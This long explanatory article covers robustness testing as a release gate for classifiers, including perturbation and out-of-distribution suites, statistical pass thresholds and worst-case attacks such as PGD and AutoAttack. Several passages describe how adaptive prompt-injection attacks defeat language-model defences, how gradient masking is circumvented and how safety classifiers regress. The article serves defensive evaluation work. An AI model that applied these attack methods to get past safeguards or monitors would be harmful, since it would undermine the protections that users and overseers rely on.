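# Robustness testing as a release gate for classifiers: perturbation, out-of-distribution and edge-case suites

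## What a release gate for a classifier is and what it tests

Robustness testing checks whether a system still works under difficult conditions. For a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several categories, this means testing it on three kinds of difficult input: ordinary inputs with small alterations, inputs unlike anything in the training data, and borderline cases where the right answer is easy to miss. A release gate is a rule that lets a classifier go into service only if its results on such tests meet stated requirements.

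Classifiers filter spam, detect malware and hate speech, check that a face in front of a camera belongs to a live person, and screen requests to AI language models for dangerous content. In each of these uses, some people benefit from the classifier's errors and will try to cause them. High accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier will perform after release.

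### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers compute a number and then use it to choose a label. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes an email filter, SpamBayes, that gives each word a spam score according to how often the word occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter then compares the whole message's score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

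In a hypothetical example, a parcel depot X-rays every parcel, and a classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the parcel is to hold something dangerous. The depot sets the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a parcel, at 0.5. Staff then test the classifier on 10,000 harmless parcels and 200 dangerous ones. It flags 100 of the harmless parcels, a false positive rate of 1%, and fails to flag 10 of the dangerous ones, a miss rate of 5%. With the threshold at 0.3, the same classifier might flag 400 harmless parcels and miss only 4 dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false positives without making the classifier itself any better or worse. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier that flags every parcel has a miss rate of 0%.

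The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out the rule for a spam filter. In its simplest form, the filter should flag an input when the odds that it is malicious exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a miss. If the depot judges a missed weapon to be 100 times as bad as a needlessly opened parcel, it should flag a parcel when the odds that it contains a weapon exceed 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. A threshold of 0.5 is then far too high, provided that a score of 0.01 means about a 1% chance.

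### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a suite of test inputs, a metric to score the results, a pass threshold, and someone with the authority to hold the release. Without that authority, the test is only a measurement. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, add that a tester has to state which system is under test, how it should behave and under what disturbance. The depot's gate might require the filter to miss at most 3% of 2,000 dangerous test parcels and flag at most 2% of harmless ones, with the head of security authorized to stop the launch.

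The pass threshold is easy to confuse with the decision threshold, which is a setting of the classifier that affects which parcels the filter flags. The pass threshold is a setting of the gate, and loosening it lets a worse filter into service without changing the filter itself. A developer in a hurry can pass the gate by changing either threshold, so the depot's gate limits both kinds of error at once.

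Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, defines a gate as an acceptance suite that exists before the feature it will test, so that whoever builds the feature cannot adjust the target afterwards. Soni was writing about software that rewrites its own rules, but people with a launch date are just as tempted to adjust the target. He also requires the whole suite to run again on every change, in case a new feature breaks something that passed an earlier gate.

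Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate in daily use for a marketing assistant built on a language model. The gate checks five metrics, including the share of safety tests passed, which must reach 95%. A build that meets all five thresholds goes forward. The gate rejects a build if any metric falls below 70% of its threshold, and engineers decide on any build in between. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds, both for failing to cite evidence. Maiorano then recomputed the decisions without the evidence metric and found that the gate would have passed both builds, because a gate can stop only the failures that its suite measures.

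A release gate should have a rule for missing test results. The automated gate that NVIDIA documents for language models does not certify a release if a required benchmark has no result. Without such a rule, a team could avoid failing a hard test by not running it.

Like a classifier, a release gate can err in either direction, by passing a bad model or rejecting a good one. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) treats the gate's strictness as a design problem in which both errors have consequences.

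### Who chooses the test inputs

Test suites differ most usefully in who, or what, picks the inputs.

In a perturbation test, a search algorithm chooses the test inputs. A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave its correct label the same. The algorithm starts from an X-ray image of a knife that the depot's filter correctly flags, alters some pixels slightly, checks the filter's score, keeps the alterations that lower it and repeats. It stops when the score drops below the decision threshold or when it reaches the limit on how much the image may change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered input x′ as a successful attack on x if the classifier gets it wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance. With one common choice of D, no single pixel may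 change by more than ε. The budget keeps the changes small enough that the image still shows a knife and its correct label stays the same. A distance limit is unsuitable for some other inputs, such as malware, because an attacker can change a program as much as he likes as long as it still does its damage.

An out-of-distribution test takes its inputs from a source or category that the training data did not represent. For example, the depot might buy a scanner from a different manufacturer, or start handling freight from a port that ships mostly machine parts, and staff would run the filter on those images. The tester uses whatever images the new source supplies, rather than searching for ones that fool the filter, and measures how far performance drops.

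For an edge-case test, the depot asks a customs officer to choose the items. She picks a toy pistol, a boxed set of kitchen knives, a paperweight made from a spent shell, and a real pistol taken apart and spread among plumbing fittings. There may be only a few dozen such cases, but she chooses each for a reason, so a failure helps identify what the filter confuses. Edge cases can also come from records of past trouble. Maiorano's test bank includes some that surfaced when staff used the product themselves.

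These suites overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a suite of 75 image corruptions. These alter the input, as a perturbation test does, but they come from a list rather than from a search against the particular classifier. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) points out that an attacker can also cause a distribution shift on purpose, as when a smuggler learns that the filter has never seen a ceramic blade and posts ceramic blades. Owotogbe and colleagues write that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to the others, so a depot that has run only the pixel test still knows very little about how its new scanner will handle other changes.

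### Average case and worst case

The same suite can yield a reassuring number or an alarming one, depending on how the tester adds up the results. For a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y, Hendrycks and Dietterich set the two measures side by side:

- average case: the mean, over all corruptions c in the suite, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y
- worst case: the minimum, over all perturbations δ smaller than the budget, of the probability that f(x + δ) = y

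An average score can hide a failure on one test. *TestifAI* (2026) scores each test by the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right, then averages the scores over the suite. If the depot's filter scored 99% under nine kinds of distortion and 40% under a tenth, its average would be 93.1%, but a smuggler would use the tenth kind.

A classifier's accuracy under random noise can be far higher than its accuracy under changes chosen to cause errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51%. When they used an optimisation procedure to search for harmful changes, accuracy fell to 0% with alterations about one sixteenth the size of the noise. Such changes are rare, so random sampling almost never finds one, but a search guided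 by the classifier's errors finds them easily. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

The usual worst-case metric is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after an attack has searched for a permitted perturbation that causes an error. Measuring it exactly would require checking every permitted perturbation, which is rarely feasible, so testers rely on the best search they have. A weak search misses failures and so overstates robust accuracy.

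### Attacks that stay fixed and attacks that adapt

A fixed attack set is a set of attacks that the tester chooses in advance and does not change in response to the system being tested. The depot might keep 500 images of disguised weapons and run every new version of the filter on them. This takes little effort and lets the depot compare versions. But the developers soon know those 500 images well, and a filter can get better at classifying them without getting better at anything else.

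An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to target the defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation and consider tests without them to be "of very limited utility". They argue that existing attacks, which were developed against existing defences, may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its safety. For example, some defences only disrupt the signal that a standard search follows. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who knows about the disruption can search for them another way.

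A defence that withstands fixed attacks can still fail against attacks that adapt to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read. The strongest defences had low attack success rates against fixed templates, but rates of up to 50.0% against a procedure that revised its text in response to outcomes. The comparison used one small model, Qwen3-4B, so the exact figure may not hold for other models. The pattern is more general, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites repeated breaks of the same kind. Its own tests use attackers who know the defence they face, except for one defence where, it notes, the budget was too small.

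### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A test result holds for a particular attacker. A threat model describes what that attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend. The depot's smuggler wants dangerous parcels to look harmless and has no interest in making harmless ones look dangerous. He can rearrange the contents of a box, but he will stop when the disguise costs more than the shipment is worth. Dalvi and colleagues built such a limit into their model of the spammer, who gains nothing from an email so garbled that it no longer sells the product.

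People usually disagree about how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, a smuggler who posts trial parcels and notes which ones arrive opened has black-box access and sees only the system's decisions, not its scores.

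Carlini and colleagues advise against testing only against black-box attackers, even though these are the realistic ones. They follow the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A classifier that is robust to an attacker who knows everything about it is also robust to one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. Secrecy may also give little protection, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

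It is harder to match a test to what a real attacker can change. A pixel-level test alters the X-ray image directly, but the smuggler can only change how the box is packed. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-perturbation tests match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum because a classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

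### Origins

Software engineers were testing for robustness before machine learning was involved. In the 1990s the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University tested how operating systems handled exceptional inputs to their functions, and crashed some of them completely. Such tests targeted failures caused by accident or carelessness, but spam filters also faced deliberate opponents. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described filters that worked well at first and then got worse as spammers learned to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones. They modelled the contest as a game in which each side responds to the other's last move, and assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek soon dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and studied how an attacker could probe a filter to learn enough to attack it.

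Deep neural networks have the same weakness. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give a wrong answer, and that the altered images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. They named such inputs adversarial examples. The problem has persisted, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still takes that observation as its starting point. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) objected to dating the whole field from this discovery, since spam researchers had met the problem a decade earlier. Drawing on that spam research, they recommended that designers simulate likely attacks, build countermeasures where needed, and repeat the process before deploying the system, which amounts to a release gate.

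## What a pass threshold establishes

Suppose the parcel depot adds a stricter requirement to its gate. Staff pack 1,000 parcels with disguised weapons, and the filter may go into service only if it flags every one. The filter flags all 1,000, but it could still miss disguised weapons in real traffic, and the head of security has to judge how often it will.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

If the filter's true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that it misses nothing in 1,000 tests is (1 − p)^1000. At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 1 in 23,000, so the depot can rule out 1%. At 0.1%, the chance is 37%, so the depot can't rule out 0.1%. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives about 0.3%. For n tests, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is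 about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial had, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to test suites for language models. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, can at best give an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or one failure in 174. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of a clean result. A clean result on 299 prompts is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, so Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude that such benchmarks are close to worthless. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts, and for failures much rarer than that, Kaur thinks developers should look for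 other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

A gate can require the upper bound on the error rate to fall below a set tolerance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, set a tolerance of 20% for false admissions before the test and recorded none among 20 components. The upper bound was 13.9%, so the result passed, but it would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

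### Fifty failures in 1,000 tests

Most gates tolerate some failures. Suppose the limit is a miss rate of 5% and the filter misses 50 parcels out of 1,000. The measured rate is exactly 5%, but another 1,000 parcels would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% Wilson interval collects all the true rates p that fit the measured rate p̂ reasonably well, meaning that

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

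For 50 failures in 1,000, the interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The filter's true failure rate may be below or above 5%, so the result does not establish that the filter meets a 5% limit. The whole interval would be under 5% only if the filter missed no more than 36 of the 1,000 parcels.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which uses the measured rate under the square root instead of the true one. With no failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even after only five tests. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found the Wald interval erratic even where textbooks call it safe. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small samples, and a variant similar to Wilson's for larger ones. At 1,000 tests, the three recommended intervals are nearly the same.

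The depot also has to decide what to do when the interval includes the 5% limit. If it passes such filters, it rewards small tests. A filter that missed two parcels out of 20 would pass, because its interval would run from about 3% to 30%. If the depot instead requires the upper end to be below 5%, the developer has to show that the filter meets the limit, and can do so for a good filter by testing it on more parcels.

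### Many attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of getting past a filter, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.997^k, or about 26% for 100 attempts and 95% for 1,000. (The 95% follows from the rule of three, by which 1,000 tests with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate.) So a filter could pass a demanding test and still be easy for a persistent attacker to beat.

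Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, although these figures are calculated as if they were. Posting the same parcel twice will usually give the same result, and some disguises work far more often than others. The AI developer Anthropic published an example in the July 2026 system card, or safety report, for its language model Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 prompt-injection attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. In one configuration, without extra safeguards, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes came in a single scenario, where 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

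Other prompt-injection tests support the same conclusion. The table below adds figures from Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column shows what the one-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | Reported by | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
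|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed agent tasks | Anthropic | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | Anthropic | 0.3% | 10.0% within 200 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding | Anthropic | 17.7% | 70.0% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong known attacks | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) offers an explanation for why the chance that every attempt fails, averaged across prompts, shrinks much more slowly than the formula implies. For any single jailbreak prompt, this chance shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But prompts differ a great deal in how likely they are to work, and once the more effective ones have succeeded, the remaining failures come mostly from prompts that rarely work.

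Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A smuggler who sees which parcels arrive unopened can send more of the same kind and tell others what worked. The 26% is therefore a poor forecast for any real smuggler, but it shows why a failure rate per attempt should be reported with an assumed number of attempts.

Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast risk at larger scales from a small test. They estimated each test query's probability of producing the harmful output, rather than recording only whether it failed, and extrapolated from the ten highest estimates. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse cases. This is useful for a release gate because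 a developer can anticipate failures before any test query has failed. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that attackers do not adapt.

### What the bound covers

The depot's 0.3% bound applies only to parcels drawn in the same way as its test parcels. In an extreme case adapted from Kaur, the filter misses every ceramic blade, the test contains none, and smugglers send almost nothing else. The filter then gets a clean test result but has a miss rate near 100% in service. Testing another 100,000 metal weapons would lower the bound but would provide no information about the blades. After 6,000 prompt-injection attempts failed against one system, the software developer Willison (2026) similarly cautioned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. By the rule of three, those failed attempts lower the bound to 0.05%, but only for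 similar attacks.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Most of the queries came from ordinary use, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a direct comparison.

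Tests are also easy to overcount. If the depot's 1,000 parcels use only 100 disguises, with ten parcels to each, results for the same disguise will tend to agree. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per disguise and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 parcels count as about 526 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.6%. For attackers who adapt, Kaur counts even more strictly, treating a hundred probes from one expert, each building on the last, as a single trial.

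A pass threshold needs a defined unit, such as attempts or scenarios. In coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. A gate that required an attack success rate below 1% would pass the model if it counted attempts but fail it if it counted scenarios.

### When harmful inputs are rare

Test results on harmless parcels need the same scrutiny. Suppose the depot handles a million parcels a month and 1 in 10,000 holds something dangerous. A filter that detects 99% of dangerous parcels and has a false positive rate of 1% will flag 99 of the 100 dangerous parcels and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct. Both test results were accurate, but harmless parcels are so common that 1% of them is about a hundred times the number of dangerous ones.

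Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the same figures for a medical test before considering software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small site that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them. Too many false positives can therefore cause people to miss real intrusions, and these misses would not appear in any test of the classifier.

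The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that an input is harmful, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false positive rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violence, uses this formula to calculate how selective a flag must be to be right half the time. If 1% of cases are positive, the tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a positive case as a negative one. At the depot's base rate, the factor is 9,999, which would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%. Staff would have to run about 30,000 harmless parcels without a single flag to establish that rate by the rule of three.

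The depot may not need flags that are right half the time. If opening a parcel takes five minutes, 10,098 flags a month take about 840 hours, or five or six full-time inspectors, and the depot may think that worth paying for. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that a bank defending against impersonation can accept more false alarms if each one leads to a callback before a large transfer than if each one blocks a routine call. It also shows how much the base rate matters. If a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions, 47.6% of its interventions are correct when 1% of interactions are attacks, and 8.3% are correct when 0.1% are attacks.

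### Misses at a fixed false positive rate

A developer can reduce a classifier's misses by lowering its decision threshold, so two classifiers are comparable only at the same false positive rate. Otherwise the tester may choose the wrong one. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, with and without written reasoning before the label. Reasoning improved accuracy. At the default threshold of 0.5, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe text but also flagged 15.3% of safe text. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, the model caught 13.8% of unsafe text with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

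The collapse occurred because reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, including the wrong ones. In one example from a similar model, the score of a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A stricter threshold removes false positives by discarding flags with middling scores, so it cannot remove false positives with scores near 1 without discarding the correct flags too. A gate based on accuracy would have selected the reasoning mode, even for a service that could tolerate only 1% false positives.

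### Failures inside an average

Even at a fixed false positive rate, an overall miss rate can hide a group of inputs that the classifier always gets wrong. For this reason, *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a set of street images for testing systems that warn pedestrians about obstacles, reports results separately for each type of object. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in its test images, so a detector could do well overall while missing every fire hydrant. The depot's original gate, which allowed the filter to miss 3% of 2,000 dangerous parcels, has the same flaw. If 50 of the parcels held ceramic blades and the filter missed all 50 but nothing else, its miss rate would be 2.5% and it would pass.

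Separate limits for each group would catch this, but each group would then need its own sample. Testing fifty ceramic blades with no misses would only put an upper bound of about 6% on their miss rate. Reducing misses in a weak group can also mean reviewing many more flags. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports a chest X-ray classifier that, at its default threshold, missed 47.1% of positive cases of rare conditions and raised 4.9 flags for those conditions per 100 studies. An intermediate setting missed 31.3% with 18.2 flags, and a more sensitive one missed 26.9% with 38.9 flags. The choice among them depends on how much extra work a clinic will accept to find another case.

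Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted a small number of deliberately mislabelled images in a classifier's training data, choosing images that they expected small changes to affect. They then searched for perturbations that would restore the original label. With one common defence, the attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images and 91.10% of the planted images that the classifier had learned. Robust accuracy hardly changed, so a gate that relied on it would not have detected these weak points. The researchers created the weak points themselves, so the 91.10% figure does not estimate the attack's success rate on natural images.

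### Running the suite until it passes

A classifier whose true miss rate is above the limit can still pass by luck. If the gate allows up to 50 misses in 1,000 and the filter's true miss rate is 6%, the filter has about a 10% chance of passing. If the developers may try again with fresh parcels, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is 41%, even if the filter hasn't improved. Readers can't tell how many tries there were from a report that mentions only the successful run, so the gate's rules should limit the number of runs, or at least require that all of them be recorded.

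Repairs between runs weaken the evidence in another way. Suppose the filter misses 30 parcels out of 1,000, and the developers retrain it on those 30 until it catches them. The next run is clean, but the filter's miss rate on new parcels could still be close to 3%. The rule of three would put it below 0.3%, but that rule assumes that nobody has fitted the filter to the test parcels. This overfitting to the suite can happen even without training on the test inputs, because developers who try 20 changes and keep the one with the best score will tend to pick a change that happens to suit those parcels. Researchers have studied how much this matters in practice most closely in image classifiers.

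Rerunning an old suite after every change, as Soni's rule requires, is still useful. If the previous version caught a parcel and the new one misses it, something has got worse, however often staff have used that parcel. The depot can keep the old suite to find such regressions and estimate the miss rate from fresh parcels that the developers never see. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such test sets, and that developers publish their harm categories and decision criteria before testing. Old suites can also become too easy. Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, because the results no longer distinguished between models.

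### Where pass thresholds come from

So far the depot has chosen its limits arbitrarily. Real developers often start from the version already in service. An absolute gate compares a test result with a fixed number, whereas a regression gate compares it with the previous version's result. In a talk for the security conference organiser SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes a working rule for a classifier that screens prompts to language models. Automated attackers continually probe the live classifier, and the team retrains it on the attacks it missed and the legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. The retrained version ships only if the detection rate does not fall and false positives stay within a set limit. The detection requirement is a regression gate, and the limit on false positives works as an absolute gate.

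"Holds" needs a definition, because two versions rarely score the same. If one version fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts the chance is 22.6%, so a small suite will usually miss a regression of this size. A gate that lets detection fall by one percentage point per release could also allow a fall of ten points over ten releases, unless it compares each version with a fixed reference as well.

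A classifier can regress even when nobody changes it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines classifiers that monitor a language model's internals and keep the same decision threshold when the developer updates the model. Under its rule, a classifier is damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. A fall can mean that the classifier has become less sensitive to all inputs, including harmful ones.

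A threshold can also be based on how competing models perform. On a benchmark of prompt injections, Anthropic put the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for the best model from another company. The conditions were not identical, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. More importantly, the best model available can still be inadequate for its intended use. A 2.0% chance of losing private data may be unacceptable however rivals perform. The result also depends on which model is chosen for comparison. On the coding tasks, Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, against which 7.03% of attempts succeeded, but somewhat worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 5, against which 0.31% did.

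Many limits are conventions. Nobody derived the 5% behind a 95% bound from the damage a missed weapon can do, and a 1% false positive rate is popular partly because it is a round number. A shared convention still makes results comparable and prevents a developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the score. Certification schemes go further and write numeric limits into their rules.

Estimating the harm from failures gives a reason for choosing a particular threshold. With 100 dangerous parcels a month, a miss rate of 5% lets five through. If the depot decides that it can tolerate one a month, the miss rate must be no higher than 1%, and testing about 300 representative parcels without a miss would establish that with 95% confidence. Kaur also asks how strong the evidence should be, using the same kind of ratio that Dalvi and colleagues used to set a spam filter's decision threshold.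 Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two possibilities seem equally likely before the test. The result should then shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If "safe" means half the failure rate of "unsafe", this takes 915 tests without a failure when the unsafe rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The method's weakness is that it depends on harm estimates, which a developer who wants to release the model has a reason to understate.

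A threshold can also be based on the cost of an attack. If a successful parcel earns the smuggler $9,000 and an intercepted one costs him $1,000, smuggling is profitable on average whenever his chance of success exceeds 10%, so a miss rate below that should deter him if money is all he wants. When failed attempts cost almost nothing, hardly any achievable miss rate will deter an attacker, which is why some testers of language models report a lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually get fewer attempts than its test allows, since repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The depot could limit attempts by barring any sender after one interception. If each parcel had an independent 0.3% chance of getting through, a smuggler would then use up about 330 identities per success. At $50 each, those identities would cost more than $16,000, not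 counting the lost weapons, though a smuggler who learned from each interception would pay less.

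## Image classifiers tested with worst-case perturbations

A classifier's robust accuracy score is too high if the search for worst-case perturbations misses some that fool it. For years, researchers who built image classifiers searched badly. They published defences with high robust accuracy, and others then ran better attacks that lowered the figure, sometimes to zero.

### Projected gradient descent

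The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an image that the classifier gets right and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η × sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier moves away from the correct label. Its gradient, ∇L, is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of that slope, giving +1 where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and −1 where darkening it would. PGD moves every pixel by the step size η in the direction that raises the loss. The projection P then pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

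Suppose the depot's X-ray images had only two pixels, with brightness a and b between 0 and 1, and the filter flagged an image whenever the margin m = 5b − 4a + 0.2 was above zero. An image of a knife has a = 0.50 and b = 0.40, so m is 0.20 and the filter flags it. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03 in total and takes steps of 0.02. Raising a and lowering b both reduce the margin, so the first step gives a = 0.52, b = 0.38 and a margin of 0.02. The second step gives 0.54 and 0.36, which exceeds the limit, so the projection moves the pixels back to 0.53 and 0.37. The margin is then −0.07, and the filter no longer flags the image.

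Neither pixel changed much, but the two effects added up. A real image has thousands of pixels, so much smaller changes can be enough.

The two-pixel filter has the same slope everywhere, so one large step would have found the same answer. A neural network's slope varies from point to point, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the slope at each one. PGD can still get stuck where no small step raises the loss, even though a damaging image exists elsewhere within the budget, so testers often restart it from several random points.

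In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues suggested that PGD was the "ultimate" attack among those that use only the gradient. They also trained classifiers on images that PGD had altered. This method, adversarial training, is still the basis of the strongest defences.

### Gradient masking

PGD fails when the gradient carries no information, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the two-pixel filter output only "flag" or "pass". A tiny change to a pixel would almost never alter the output, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would stay at its starting point. The tester would count the image as robust, even though the version with a = 0.53 and b = 0.37 still passes the filter.

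Gradient masking can happen by accident. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced one case to rounding. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the classifier's raw outputs are very large, p comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In one published model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD had little success. Dividing the raw outputs by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

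In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common the problem was by breaking seven defences from that year's ICLR conference, as Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*. One of their techniques replaces the part of the defence that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation, which the attacker uses only to choose the direction of each step. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried to attack their own work adaptively. A developer who wants a defence to hold may stop looking for weaknesses too early, which is a good reason for a gate to rely on someone else's attacks.

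Talluri describes a later example from 2025, diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans each input before the classifier sees it. The defense's robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradient correctly and accounted for the generator's randomness. Talluri's own software checks for signs of gradient masking before running an expensive attack, and masking was present in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure does not measure how many cases of masking the software missed, which matters more for a release gate.

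### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that did not depend on the tester's skill. In ordinary PGD, the tester chooses the step size, and a bad choice makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Their version adjusts the step size automatically, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the point with the highest loss so far.

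They also replaced the loss. The new one takes the difference between the correct label's raw output and the highest output among the other labels, then divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs overall. Multiplying every output by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so large outputs no longer shrink the gradient toward zero. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable version of ordinary PGD with the usual loss. The automatic version lowered it to only 54.00% with the usual loss but to 48.53% with the new one, so most of the improvement in the attack came from the new loss.

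AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- The first, APGD-CE, is automatic PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Targeted APGD uses the new loss and pushes the image towards a particular wrong label, trying nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, rather than for the highest loss within the budget.
- Square ignores the gradient. It changes random square patches, watches the output scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

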